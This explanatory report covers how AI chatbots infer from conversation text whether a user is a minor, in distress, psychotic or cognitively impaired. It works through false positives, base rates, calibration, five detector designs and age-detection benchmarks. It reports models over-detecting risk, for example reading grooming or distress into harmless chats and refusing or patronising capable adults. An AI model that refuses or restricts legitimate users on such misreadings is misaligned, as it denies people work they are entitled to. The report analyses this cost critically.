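# Detecting user vulnerability from conversation text and the costs of misclassification

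## What is being detected, and the two ways to be wrong

Vulnerability detection in AI chatbots means trying to infer, from what a person types, whether that person is a child, in acute distress, psychotic or manic, or cognitively impaired. OpenAI already estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users, and Anthropic scans conversations with its assistant, Claude, for talk of suicide and self-harm. The detector is often a classifier, a small model that runs alongside the assistant and scores the conversation. When the score passes a set level, the system flags the user, the conversation or the single message, and the service treats that person differently.

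### Why an assistant might need to know

The right answer to a request often depends on who is making it, but an assistant that receives only text cannot see, as a pharmacist can, that the person is about twelve, confused, or in tears. Even identically worded requests can call for different answers. For example, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write a story depicting a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even as creative writing.

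When a user has psychosis, the risk is that the model agrees with a delusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange with a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. OpenAI trains the model to respond to the fear without confirming the belief. If a novelist sent the same lines, the right response would be to help with the plot. A user with dementia may lose track of a long answer about medication or money and act on only part of it, so it would be safer to give shorter answers and check that the user has understood them.

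Some US states now require detection too. New York prohibits operating an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm in what users write and referring them to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require a protocol of this kind. Ten of the laws add protections for minors, and in most of them the duty begins once the company knows, or has good reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. A second New York law requires age checks from 1 January 2027 and bars flattery and simulated companionship,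 among other features, from minors' conversations (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026).

Responses to a flag vary widely. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a mild one, a banner with helplines and a safety-planning tool. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays away for about two hours. Other responses limit content. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, when OpenAI predicts that an account belongs to a minor, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has less graphic violence, no adverts, and limits on sexual or romantic roleplay and on unhealthy dieting material. This can happen even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up.

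Some responses affect the user's account or involve other people. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude.ai and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system and then a trained reviewer find a serious self-harm concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. For under-18s with suicidal thoughts, Altman promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents or, if that fails and harm is imminent, the authorities.

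### Four targets of different kinds

A document can verify a person's age. An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly placed in the teen version can correct the error by showing a passport or driving licence to Persona, the identity-checking company that OpenAI uses. The evidence is sometimes weaker, because in some countries Persona may ask only for a live selfie, which gives an estimated age rather than a birth date. Age also changes predictably, so researchers can still work out a person's age from a birth date they collected two years ago.

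Acute distress is a state that can change within an hour, so a label from the night before may no longer apply. No document records it, so researchers have to rely on somebody's reading of the transcript, on what the person reports when asked, or on what happened afterwards, and these can disagree. Anthropic concedes that users' intentions in such conversations are "often genuinely ambiguous". Its classifier flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thinking, so a flag on a crime writer is correct if the target is conversations about suicide but wrong if the target is people in danger.

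The topic of a message also may not reveal the speaker's age, because a message full of details about a thirteen-year-old may come from her mother. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) separates judging the speaker's likely age from judging whether content is risky, and notes that ordinary content filters only judge the content.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a period, usually of a week or more, of abnormally high or irritable mood with racing thoughts and little need for sleep. Both come in episodes, which a clinician identifies by interviewing the person, asking relatives how the person normally behaves, and ruling out drugs and physical illness. A transcript contains only a fraction of that information, and a strange belief in it may be a joke,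 a religious conviction or fiction. OpenAI describes its own measure as covering "possible signs" of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. When clinicians rated whether the model's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI. They were rating the replies, not the users' conditions, so their agreement on a diagnosis from text might be higher or lower.

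Cognitive impairment is usually lasting, though some causes, such as a medicine's side effects, can clear up. An accurate label should therefore usually stay accurate. Clinicians generally establish impairment by scoring a person on tasks of memory, attention and language, then comparing the results with those of people of similar age and schooling. Few chatbot users have taken such a test and shared the result in their messages, and muddled text can also come from tiredness, writing in a second language or dictation software. Cognitive impairment was not among OpenAI's priority areas in October 2025, which were psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

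All of this affects the reference label, which is the fact or judgement researchers score a detector against. An age detector that disagrees with a verified birth date is wrong, but when a psychosis detector disagrees with two people who read a transcript, the error could be the detector's or the readers'.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18. A detector reads their conversations and flags 170 accounts as belonging to minors. Comparing the flags with verified birth dates gives four possible outcomes for each account.

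| | Under 18 | 18 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the vulnerability, such as an adult whom the service treats as a child. In January 2026, TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported that ChatGPT's age prediction had moved several adult subscribers into the teen version. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who has the vulnerability. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which accounts registered as adult stayed in the adult version even after the testers gave their age as 13. Testers posing as children do not leave the account history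 that a real child would, so the result is stronger evidence of how the system handles a stated age than of how many real children it misses.

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of vulnerable cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the vulnerability that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Each is calculated from one column of the table, and neither measures how likely a new flag is to be correct. A moderator can get that from the top row, which gives the positive predictive value, or precision in machine-learning papers. This is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The detector is therefore wrong in slightly more than half of its flags, even though it classifies 80% of minors and 90% of adults correctly.

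The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the vulnerability is among the users screened. Here it is 10%, so there are nine adults for every minor, and wrongly flagging even a small share of the adults can produce more false flags than correct ones. The problem gets worse as the vulnerability gets rarer. A low base rate also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, a poor guide. The detector in the table classifies 890 of 1,000 users correctly, or 89%, but a detector that flagged nobody would reach 90%.

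Base rates depend on whether the system classifies a message, a conversation or an account over time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of messages did. The company said the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. They also rely on the kind of detection whose errors this report examines.

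Most detectors produce a score, and the system flags anyone whose score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose the invented service lowers its threshold and now catches 90 of the 100 minors but also flags 180 adults. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 80%, and positive predictive value drops to 90 of 270, or 33%. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the scores of minors and adults do not overlap, and people of seventeen and nineteen write too much alike for that.

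Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If the detector gives 200 users a 10% chance of being under 18, about 20 of them should be under 18. A detector can rank users correctly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving a calibrated detector's scores and its threshold would leave every flag the same but make the probabilities wrong. Calibration can also fail in a new setting. A detector tuned on a test set in which half the speakers were minors will tend to overstate the chances in a population where one in ten is a minor. Calibration matters when someone uses the scores themselves, for instance to offer a helpline at a low probability and send a case to a human reviewer only at a high one.

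Every figure in the table relies on birth dates. The same figures can be calculated with a less reliable label, but they mean less. Suppose that the 100 users are in acute distress instead, and that raters who read the transcripts recognise 75 of them and wrongly mark 25 others. A perfect detector would flag all 100 distressed users and no one else, but it would agree with the raters on only 75, so its reported sensitivity and positive predictive value would each be 75%. A worse detector that had learned to copy the raters' mistakes would score higher.

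A missing response doesn't always mean that the system failed to detect risk. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's researchers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts, and that no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can go out only after the accounts have been linked for three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so at least some of the missing alerts may have resulted from this rule rather than a classifier failure.

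### Patronising adults or missing people at risk

Those who worry most about false positives focus on the capable adult who asks a legitimate question and gets a refusal, a hotline number or a demand for identification because of an unexplained guess. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that people who used chatbots for mental health support felt frustrated, insulted and surveilled when the system misread their intent as risky, and wanted it to ask what they meant before refusing. Detection also raises a privacy objection, even when the guess is right, because a system that looks for minors has to profile everyone it examines. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* identifies the difficulty as deciding when to start profiling, since a broad trigger profiles people needlessly and a narrow one misses children who need protection.

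People who worry most about false negatives argue that a missed case can end in death, while an adult flagged by mistake can dismiss a banner or prove their age. The sponsors of a California bill on chatbots and children named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after what the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* calls coaching by ChatGPT. The bill requires notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Anthropic takes the same view with its helpline banner, saying it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it.

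Few people hold either position for every case. Altman takes both in his statement, promising to treat adults like adults and to default to the under-18 version whenever there is doubt about age. Two people can accept the same table of 1,000 users and still disagree about the threshold because they weigh the 90 adults against the 20 minors differently. Those weights change again if the flag leads to a phone call to a parent instead of a banner.

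California's law lets companion chatbot operators avoid guessing whether a user is a child. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 and that operators may either determine each user's age by specified methods or apply the child protections to everyone. An operator that applies them to everyone misses no children. In the invented service, it would also hold all 900 adults to the children's default of two hours a day, and it could lift the limit only for those it actually knew to be adults.

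## How a system gets from a conversation to a flag

Suppose someone types "exam tomorrow, mum won't let me out, I can't do this anymore" into a chatbot. The writer may be a fifteen-year-old, a 23-year-old nursing student who lives with her mother, a teacher pasting in a pupil's message, or a novelist trying out a line of dialogue. A system that screens for minors and for acute distress should classify these four people differently, but it can't tell them apart from the message alone.

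| Writer | Under 18? | In acute distress? | A later message that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old | Yes | Possibly | "my form tutor says I'm going to fail" |
| Nursing student | No | Possibly | "and I'm on the ward all weekend" |
| Teacher | No | No, but the pupil may be | "what should I say to her in class?" |
| Novelist | No | No | "does that sound like a real teenager?" |

### The steps

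A service can run its detector on every conversation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, propose a monitor that takes little compute to score every conversation and passes the uncertain ones to a model that takes more. For age, scoring every conversation means profiling every adult, so the system in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* first decides whether to make the inference at all. One mention of school does not start the age check, but several weak signals that agree can, so the exam and the strict mother might be enough. On 192 test requests, the system started the check in 86% of the cases that called for it, and 82% of the checks it started were justified. Misses at this step add to later ones, so a classifier that catches 90% of the minors it examines, but examines only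 86% of them, catches about 77% overall.

The service also has to choose whether to classify each message, the whole conversation or the account. Waiting for more messages gives the nursing student time to mention her ward, but it could be dangerous if the writer is suicidal. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) argue that recognising one explicit crisis message is not enough, because risk can emerge gradually through hopelessness, isolation or growing substance use. They test chatbots in conversations of up to 20 turns. Age changes slowly, so months of an account's history can help to estimate it. heise online's *Youth protection* reports that Anthropic plans to work out from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. But a long history can mislead if more than one person uses the account, as when a mother lets her daughter do homework on hers.

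Next the system extracts cues. "Exam tomorrow" suggests a student, and "mum won't let me out" suggests someone who lives with a parent and has to obey her. "I can't do this anymore" could refer to revision, to the family or to staying alive. All three are implicit cues, meaning they suggest a fact without stating it. The implicit-minor system sorts such cues under four headings: what the speaker wants, how they describe themselves, what they regularly do, and what limits their time, such as a school timetable or a work shift. It must attach a short quotation to each piece of direct evidence, so that the model's guesses cannot be presented as something the user wrote.

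People are poor judges of what their writing reveals about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans which personal attributes a language model could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. When the participants rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. The nursing student probably doesn't realize that her message reads like a child's.

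The system then has to work out whom each cue describes. In the teacher's message, the exam and the curfew belong to the pupil, and in the novelist's they belong to a character. An adult remembering her schooldays produces the same cues, but they describe her past self. The implicit-minor system therefore excludes quotations, school memories, mentions of other people and the assistant's speculation as evidence about the speaker. That rule requires the system to recognise quotations, but the teacher may have pasted the pupil's words without quotation marks. With distress cues, the pupil may be in danger even though the teacher is not, and a system that can only flag or clear the user cannot record that.

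Language models make binding errors. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, asked six models about one participant in a chat, and some answers were about the other participant. Claude 3 Opus sometimes described an adult making advances to a minor, although the prompt said both people were adults.

A system can combine weak cues by using each one to adjust the odds. Suppose one in ten users of a hypothetical service is a minor, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that minors mention an exam the next day four times as often as adults do, and mention a parent not letting them go out six times as often. If the cues were independent within each group, the odds would become 1/9 × 4 × 6 = 24/9, a probability of 73%. But adults with exams are also more likely than other adults to live with their parents, so the second cue adds less information after the first. If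 it multiplies the odds by two instead of six, they become 8/9, a probability of 47%. A later mention of a hospital shift, which adults might make fifty times as often, would bring the probability below 2%.

Few detectors built on language models do this multiplication explicitly. The implicit-minor system uses priority rules instead. A school assignment or a settled adult responsibility outranks weak cues such as emotion or family conflict. Weak cues count only when several agree and no stronger cue contradicts them.

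The result is usually a score between 0 and 1. If the exam message scores 0.47 for age, a threshold of 0.5 misses the fifteen-year-old, and a threshold of 0.4 flags all four writers, three of them wrongly. A better classifier would not help, because the four sent the same words and will get the same score until one writes something else or the assistant asks. The implicit-minor system labels a user "not a minor" when there is insufficient evidence, and its developers say this label does not verify that the user is an adult.

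### Five designs

| Design | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The words of a message | Match or no match | Ignores context and misses paraphrase |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | A message or conversation | A score | Learns surface features of its training examples |
| Language model as judge | Instructions and a transcript | A label, often with reasons and a confidence | Changes its answer with the wording of the instructions |
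| The assistant's own judgement | The conversation so far | A reply | Sympathises without finding out what is wrong |
| Activation probe | The assistant's internal activations | A score | Misfires on single charged words |

A keyword list containing "suicide" and "kill myself" would miss the exam message. If the operator adds "can't do this anymore", the list also catches messages from people giving up on a spreadsheet. Wen, Crowe and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics*, cite interviews in which Reddit moderators said the site's automatic moderation tool saved them work, but they had to check its decisions because it was insensitive to context. Lists are still useful for gathering candidate messages. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, used them to find Reddit posts that might express distress, then filtered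 the posts with a language model before asking people to judge them.

Developers can fine-tune a language model into a text classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a class, then training the model on labelled examples. Simpler classifiers learn weights for countable features. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes one that relies on features such as negative sentiment and frequent use of pronouns like "I" and "me", and reports a precision of 93% and a recall of 86%. A clinician can see why this classifier flagged someone, which is harder with a neural network. But these pronouns are also common in first-person novels, so they could contribute to a false flag.

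Fine-tuning can make a model flag more harmless messages. Wen and colleagues built a set of 100 sensitive and 100 harmless messages and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 70 messages. The original model missed 14% of the sensitive messages and flagged none of the harmless ones. The fine-tuned model found every sensitive message but also flagged 38% of the harmless ones.

When a language model acts as judge, the developer gives it instructions and the transcript, without training it further. The judge can use the whole conversation and explain its answer. Vowels and colleagues had GPT-4o score simulated mental health conversations and compared its scores with clinicians'. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but most of those items concern how well the chatbot behaved. It matched on 77.5% of ratings of the severity of the user's suicide risk, which are closer to detection. Pairs of clinicians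 agreed on 65.7% of the same ratings. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual differences and is easier to match than one colleague's ratings. The comparison also used the transcripts on which the team had calibrated the judge.

The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024), a companion study of whether models could help prevent grooming, found that some prompt designs "heavily altered model performance in troubling ways".

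The assistant can also respond directly to what it notices, without a separate detector. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated users. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, but the average for exploring the risk was 79.9, and the weakest configuration scored 22.1. Such an assistant might answer the exam message kindly but never ask what "this" means. Common Sense Media describes a related weakness in Claude, which offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm but does not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. Operators also have little control over this design because it produces a reply instead of a score, which leaves them no threshold to adjust.

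An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the assistant's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" interactions, meaning those that could lead to significant harm, which is a broader target than user vulnerability. Their preferred probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score for how high-stakes it looks and a weight for how much it counts, then converts the weighted average to a number between 0 and 1. Because the assistant has already computed the activations, running the probe takes about a millionth as much computation as running a separate language model. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

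Probes make mistakes like those of keyword lists. When a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", the probe flagged the question, but it did not do so once "emergency" was removed. In another example, the probe treated "jammer" as a warning sign but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it did not flag the message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

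They suggest using the two together. The probe scores everything, a language model re-examines the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, and the system averages the two scores. In their tests, this often matched a language model working alone at a half to a third of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes further refinements and notes that probes often detect a problem earlier than classifiers that read text. The exam message would be a good candidate for the second stage, but the language model would still need more than those twelve words to judge it.

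### Why test scores overstate accuracy in use

Researchers often test on synthetic text because they lack real conversations with known answers. Wang and colleagues point out that existing collections of chatbot conversations do not record users' true attributes, and that collecting conversations and attributes together would raise serious privacy concerns. Invented users may be easier to classify than real ones. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write messages between a first-year student and her friend, half of them "mentally safe" and half not. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 then classified between 98.5% and 100% of the selected messages correctly, but they only had to recover a distinction that GPT-4 had been told to write into the messages.

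In a more careful simulation, Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people talking to a mental health chatbot and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated users with no risk. It cannot show whether the simulated suicidal users write like real ones.

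Tests also tend to favour clear cases. McKenzie and colleagues discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, and the exam message might well have been among them. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for both training and testing, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human checks largely agreed with those labels, which reduces this concern, but the discarded cases remain untested. Detectors trained on clear examples can also miss hints. On a Chinese benchmark of implicit minor detection, a safety model trained on dialogues that stated the speaker's life stage found only 53% of minors when the dialogues implied it.

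The negative examples in a test set matter as much as the positive ones. If every adult in an age test talks about mortgages, a detector can score well by looking for school vocabulary, and it will then wrongly flag teachers, novelists and nursing students. A fair test needs to include all three groups, but a test made up mostly of such hard cases will understate accuracy on ordinary conversations.

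A detector's accuracy on single messages can differ from its accuracy on whole conversations. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 user messages would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors cluster, because someone who writes dramatically will set off the detector repeatedly, so the true chance would be lower than 18% but still well above 1%. A detector that reads the whole conversation at once avoids this problem, but may miss one desperate sentence in pages of homework.

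How trustworthy a flag looks depends most on the mix of cases. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes, and 160 of the 200 simulated users in *K-Bench* carried some risk. At the probe's 43% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate, about 98% of flags are correct when half the cases are high-stakes, but only 30% of flags are correct when one conversation in a hundred is.

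### Language models that find too much risk

The 2024 grooming study by Prosser and Edwards is an early demonstration of over-detection. They used eight chats that they classed as free of grooming, four between adults and four between minors. Half of the chats were innocuous and half were sexually explicit. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mistral eight questions about each chat, repeating each question ten times, and scored the 3,840 answers by hand.

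The models were more likely to report grooming when the prompt mentioned it. LLaMA 2 averaged the top score of 2 when asked whether one child in a harmless chat was "at risk", meaning that it found no grooming and gave good evidence. It averaged −0.5 when asked whether the same child was "at risk of online grooming", on a scale where −1 means a mistaken finding of possible grooming. Claude 3 Opus interpreted a girl's liking for Justin Bieber as a sign that she sought male approval, and LLaMA 2 and Mistral interpreted a boy's interest in "stuff" as an interest in drugs. ChatGPT 4 performed better than the others.

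The study included no real grooming chats, so it cannot show whether the more suspicious models would also have caught more predators. The researchers could not verify the ages people gave in the chats, and their scoring rewarded respect for autonomy, which some readers would weigh differently in a sexual chat between a 17-year-old and a 14-year-old. All six models are now old, but the effect of the question carries over to newer systems, because a developer who writes "check this conversation for signs of suicide risk" also names the danger.

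Later work finds that some models over-detect distress and others under-detect it. Aquilina and colleagues collected judgements from 321 people on 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers and fathers. When members of the relevant community saw no distress or only mild distress, the smaller, openly available models' ratings matched theirs 31 to 44% of the time, and most of the errors were overestimates. People from outside the community, who did not know where a post came from, overestimated distress in 18% of posts and underestimated it in 19%, so being an outsider does not explain the models' bias.

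Among the larger commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated distress in 28.5% of posts and underestimated it in 9.2%, while Claude Opus 4 overestimated it in 9.6% and underestimated it in 33.7%. GPT-5's errors were nearly balanced overall, but it rated mild cases too high and at least 39% of the moderate or severe ones too low, so a system with this pattern would trouble people who are fine and also miss people in distress.

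The models' written reasons suggest that some of the inflation happens because the models choose a severity level based on an emotionally loaded phrase, whatever the surrounding story. *Menta* (2025), which presents a small language model for predicting mental health on a user's own device, gives a similar example in which another model, Qwen-3, labelled a writer stressed because of phrases such as "cold feet" and "99% sure". "I can't do this anymore" is the sort of phrase that would mislead a model in this way. This explanation is tentative, because written reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

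Aquilina and colleagues also told the openly available models which community each post came from. Overestimates fell and underestimates rose, much as they would after a change in threshold. Their sample favoured posts with strong emotional language, which may have exaggerated the overestimates, and public posts differ from private messages to a chatbot. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 differed so much on the same posts that an operator cannot assume which way a new model will err.

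### Whether a stated confidence is a probability

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence that the exam message comes from a minor. It can produce that number by writing it as text or, as in one method McKenzie and colleagues used, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, one calling the case high-stakes and the other low-stakes. Neither method measures how often the model has been right, so an operator can treat the number as a probability only after checking the model's confidence scores against actual outcomes.

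The implicit-minor system's language model outputs a confidence score, but the published evaluation uses the score only to rank dialogues from least to most likely to involve a minor, which leaves its calibration untested. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so they send cases near the median score, rather than near 0.5, to the second model. Prosser and Edwards saw models label the same chat harmless in one run and grooming in the next, and a confidence score for either answer would not show this. Running the model ten times would reveal the inconsistency, but the model could also give the same wrong answer every time.

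A classifier can be well calibrated on a particular dataset. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety* reports an expected calibration error of 2.98% for its anxiety classifier. To calculate this measure, researchers group predictions with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the actual share of positives in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The classifier was built on word features and social media posts, so this result is little evidence of how well calibrated a chatbot's number is when it is asked how sure it is.

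An operator that knows what share of its users are minors can correct a score calibrated on a population with a different share. Suppose a classifier gives a speaker an 80% probability of being a minor, or odds of 4 to 1, and this score is accurate for a test set where half the speakers are minors. In a service where one user in ten is a minor, the starting odds are 1 to 9 rather than 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. This correction assumes that minors and adults in the service each write like those in the test set. The operator can check the corrected scores against verified birth dates for a sample of its users, but to check scores for distress, it would have to find out whether the sampled users were actually distressed.

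## How well age can be told from dialogue

Researchers seldom have both a person's conversations and their birth date, so they usually test age detectors against weaker labels. In one detailed test, a language model invented the speakers. Another test used real Reddit posts, but nobody verified the writers' ages. ChatGPT's age prediction runs on real accounts, but its reported error rate comes from unnamed people quoted in the press.

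### From author profiling to dialogue

Researchers tried to infer age from text, a task called author profiling, long before chatbots were common. In the PAN shared tasks, research teams identified writers' age and gender, and later which variety of a language they used. According to *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, benchmarks of this kind usually treat a text as a static profile and look for stable patterns in it. That approach suits blogs better than conversations, where the useful clue may appear late and may describe someone other than the writer, such as a daughter.

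Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that large language models can also infer private attributes from indirect cues in what people mention about their lives. Someone who writes in a mature style can still reveal their age by complaining about a school timetable.

### A benchmark of implied age

The implicit-minor system was tested on 8,328 Chinese dialogues that its developers had generated for the purpose. Of these, 4,338 draw on anonymised requests for psychological help, and the other 3,990 use topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult curricula or examinations. In the second group, the source material determines the age label, so the user is labelled a minor if the topic comes from school and an adult if it comes from a professional examination.

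The training and validation dialogues all state the speaker's stage of life, but none of the 1,665 test dialogues does, so a system has to infer it from cues such as routines and responsibilities. The test set contains 833 minors and 832 adults, and the researchers chose adults who resemble teenagers. Some are young adults with the kinds of personal problems that adolescents have, and others are studying at university or preparing for professional exams. A detector that looks for exams and family arguments would flag many of these adults as minors.

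The table gives average rates over three runs, with approximate counts calculated from those rates.

| System | Minors found, of 833 | Adults wrongly flagged, of 832 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured system | 753 | 52 | 0.904 | 0.936 |
| Same language model, prompted directly | 735 | 149 | 0.882 | 0.832 |
| Fine-tuned safeguard model | 440 | 51 | 0.528 | 0.896 |
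| Fine-tuned safeguard model with the added structure | 606 | 103 | 0.727 | 0.854 |
| Fine-tuned Chinese text classifier | 530 | 256 | 0.636 | 0.674 |

The structured system and the direct prompt both use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The direct prompt already tells the model to work out whom each cue describes. The added structure reduces the number of wrongly flagged adults by about two thirds and missed minors from 98 to 80. Because both errors fall, a change of threshold alone can't explain the improvement.

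The safeguard model, built to recognise harmful content, rarely flags an adult but misses almost half the minors, probably because it learned in training to rely on stated ages and life stages. The structured system also has trouble with implied cues. The final versions from two of the three runs flagged no adults in the validation dialogues, but the system flagged about 6% of adults in the test dialogues.

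The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. One part, which they call contextual support, gives the model up to three similar training dialogues for comparison, along with information about timing and rules for particular scenarios. Without it, sensitivity rose slightly to 0.923, but positive predictive value fell to 0.867, and the number of wrongly flagged adults more than doubled, to about 118. Average precision, which summarises how well the scores rank minors above adults across all thresholds, also fell, from 0.957 to 0.925, so the change was not just the effect of a lower threshold. The researchers removed the three kinds of support together, so the result does not show which helps most.

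The researchers also removed the requirement to quote the dialogue as evidence. Sensitivity fell to 0.861, so the system missed about 36 more minors, while positive predictive value rose slightly to 0.943. The researchers think the requirement helps the system retain cues that are weak on their own or spread over several messages.

The system's instructions also went through several rounds of revision. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, analyzed the errors on the validation dialogues and proposed 25 changes over the three runs, 11 of which passed the developers' automatic checks. The original instructions had a sensitivity of 0.893 and a positive predictive value of 0.901 on the test set, so revision mostly reduced the number of wrongly flagged adults, from about 82 to 52.

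These results are strong for a test in which no speaker states an age. But the researchers wrote each dialogue to contain clues to the speaker's stage of life, and many real conversations contain none. A fourteen-year-old who asks for a pancake recipe may write nothing that an adult wouldn't. The sensitivity of 0.904 therefore applies to minors who leave clues, and a service would probably detect a smaller share of all minors from dialogue. The clues also come from Chinese school and family life, and the developers have not yet tested the system in other languages or on a real platform. Positive predictive value would also be lower on a service where most users are adults, because half the speakers in the test are minors.

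### How well people do

Fifty non-experts aged 20 to 30 judged 40 of the test dialogues. The researchers had chosen a set with many difficult cases. On average, the non-experts classified 72.6% of the dialogues correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

| Type of dialogue | Number | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 83.4% |
| Adversarial | 10 | 80.8% |
| Hard | 15 | 65.7% |
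| Boundary | 5 | 54.8% |

The readers also disagreed with one another. Two readers picked at random gave the same answer about 70% of the time, but with only two possible answers they would agree about half the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.405, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Readers were more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 55.2% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 79.0% at the highest. A moderator who feels certain about a similar case would therefore still be wrong about one time in five. Combining readers' judgements helped more, as the majority answer was correct for 86.8% of the 38 dialogues that had a majority. The readers split 25 to 25 on the other two dialogues, each of which had a speaker labelled as a minor.

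The structured system did not clearly beat the readers. Its three runs scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% on the same 40 dialogues, although its accuracy on the full test set was about 92% in each run. Each run produced its own version of the instructions, so versions with nearly identical overall scores can give quite different results on difficult cases. Some of the variation may be chance, since the best and worst runs differ by only seven dialogues.

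A reader could reasonably disagree with the age label. If the language model that generated a dialogue made a seventeen-year-old sound like a university student, "adult" was a sensible answer, but the scoring counts it as an error.

### Finding teenagers on Reddit

To study how teenagers describe their relationships with AI companions, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for real Reddit posts by people aged 13 to 17. Their prompt accepts a direct statement of age. Otherwise, it requires either one very strong sign of teenage life and a moderate one, or at least three moderate signs. Slang and an emotional tone are not enough on their own.

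In a check of 1,000 posts, the classifier had a positive predictive value of 0.954 and a sensitivity of 0.740. That is a reasonable compromise for researchers who need a clean collection of posts, but it would be harder to accept for a company trying to protect every child on its service, because the classifier would miss about a quarter of them.

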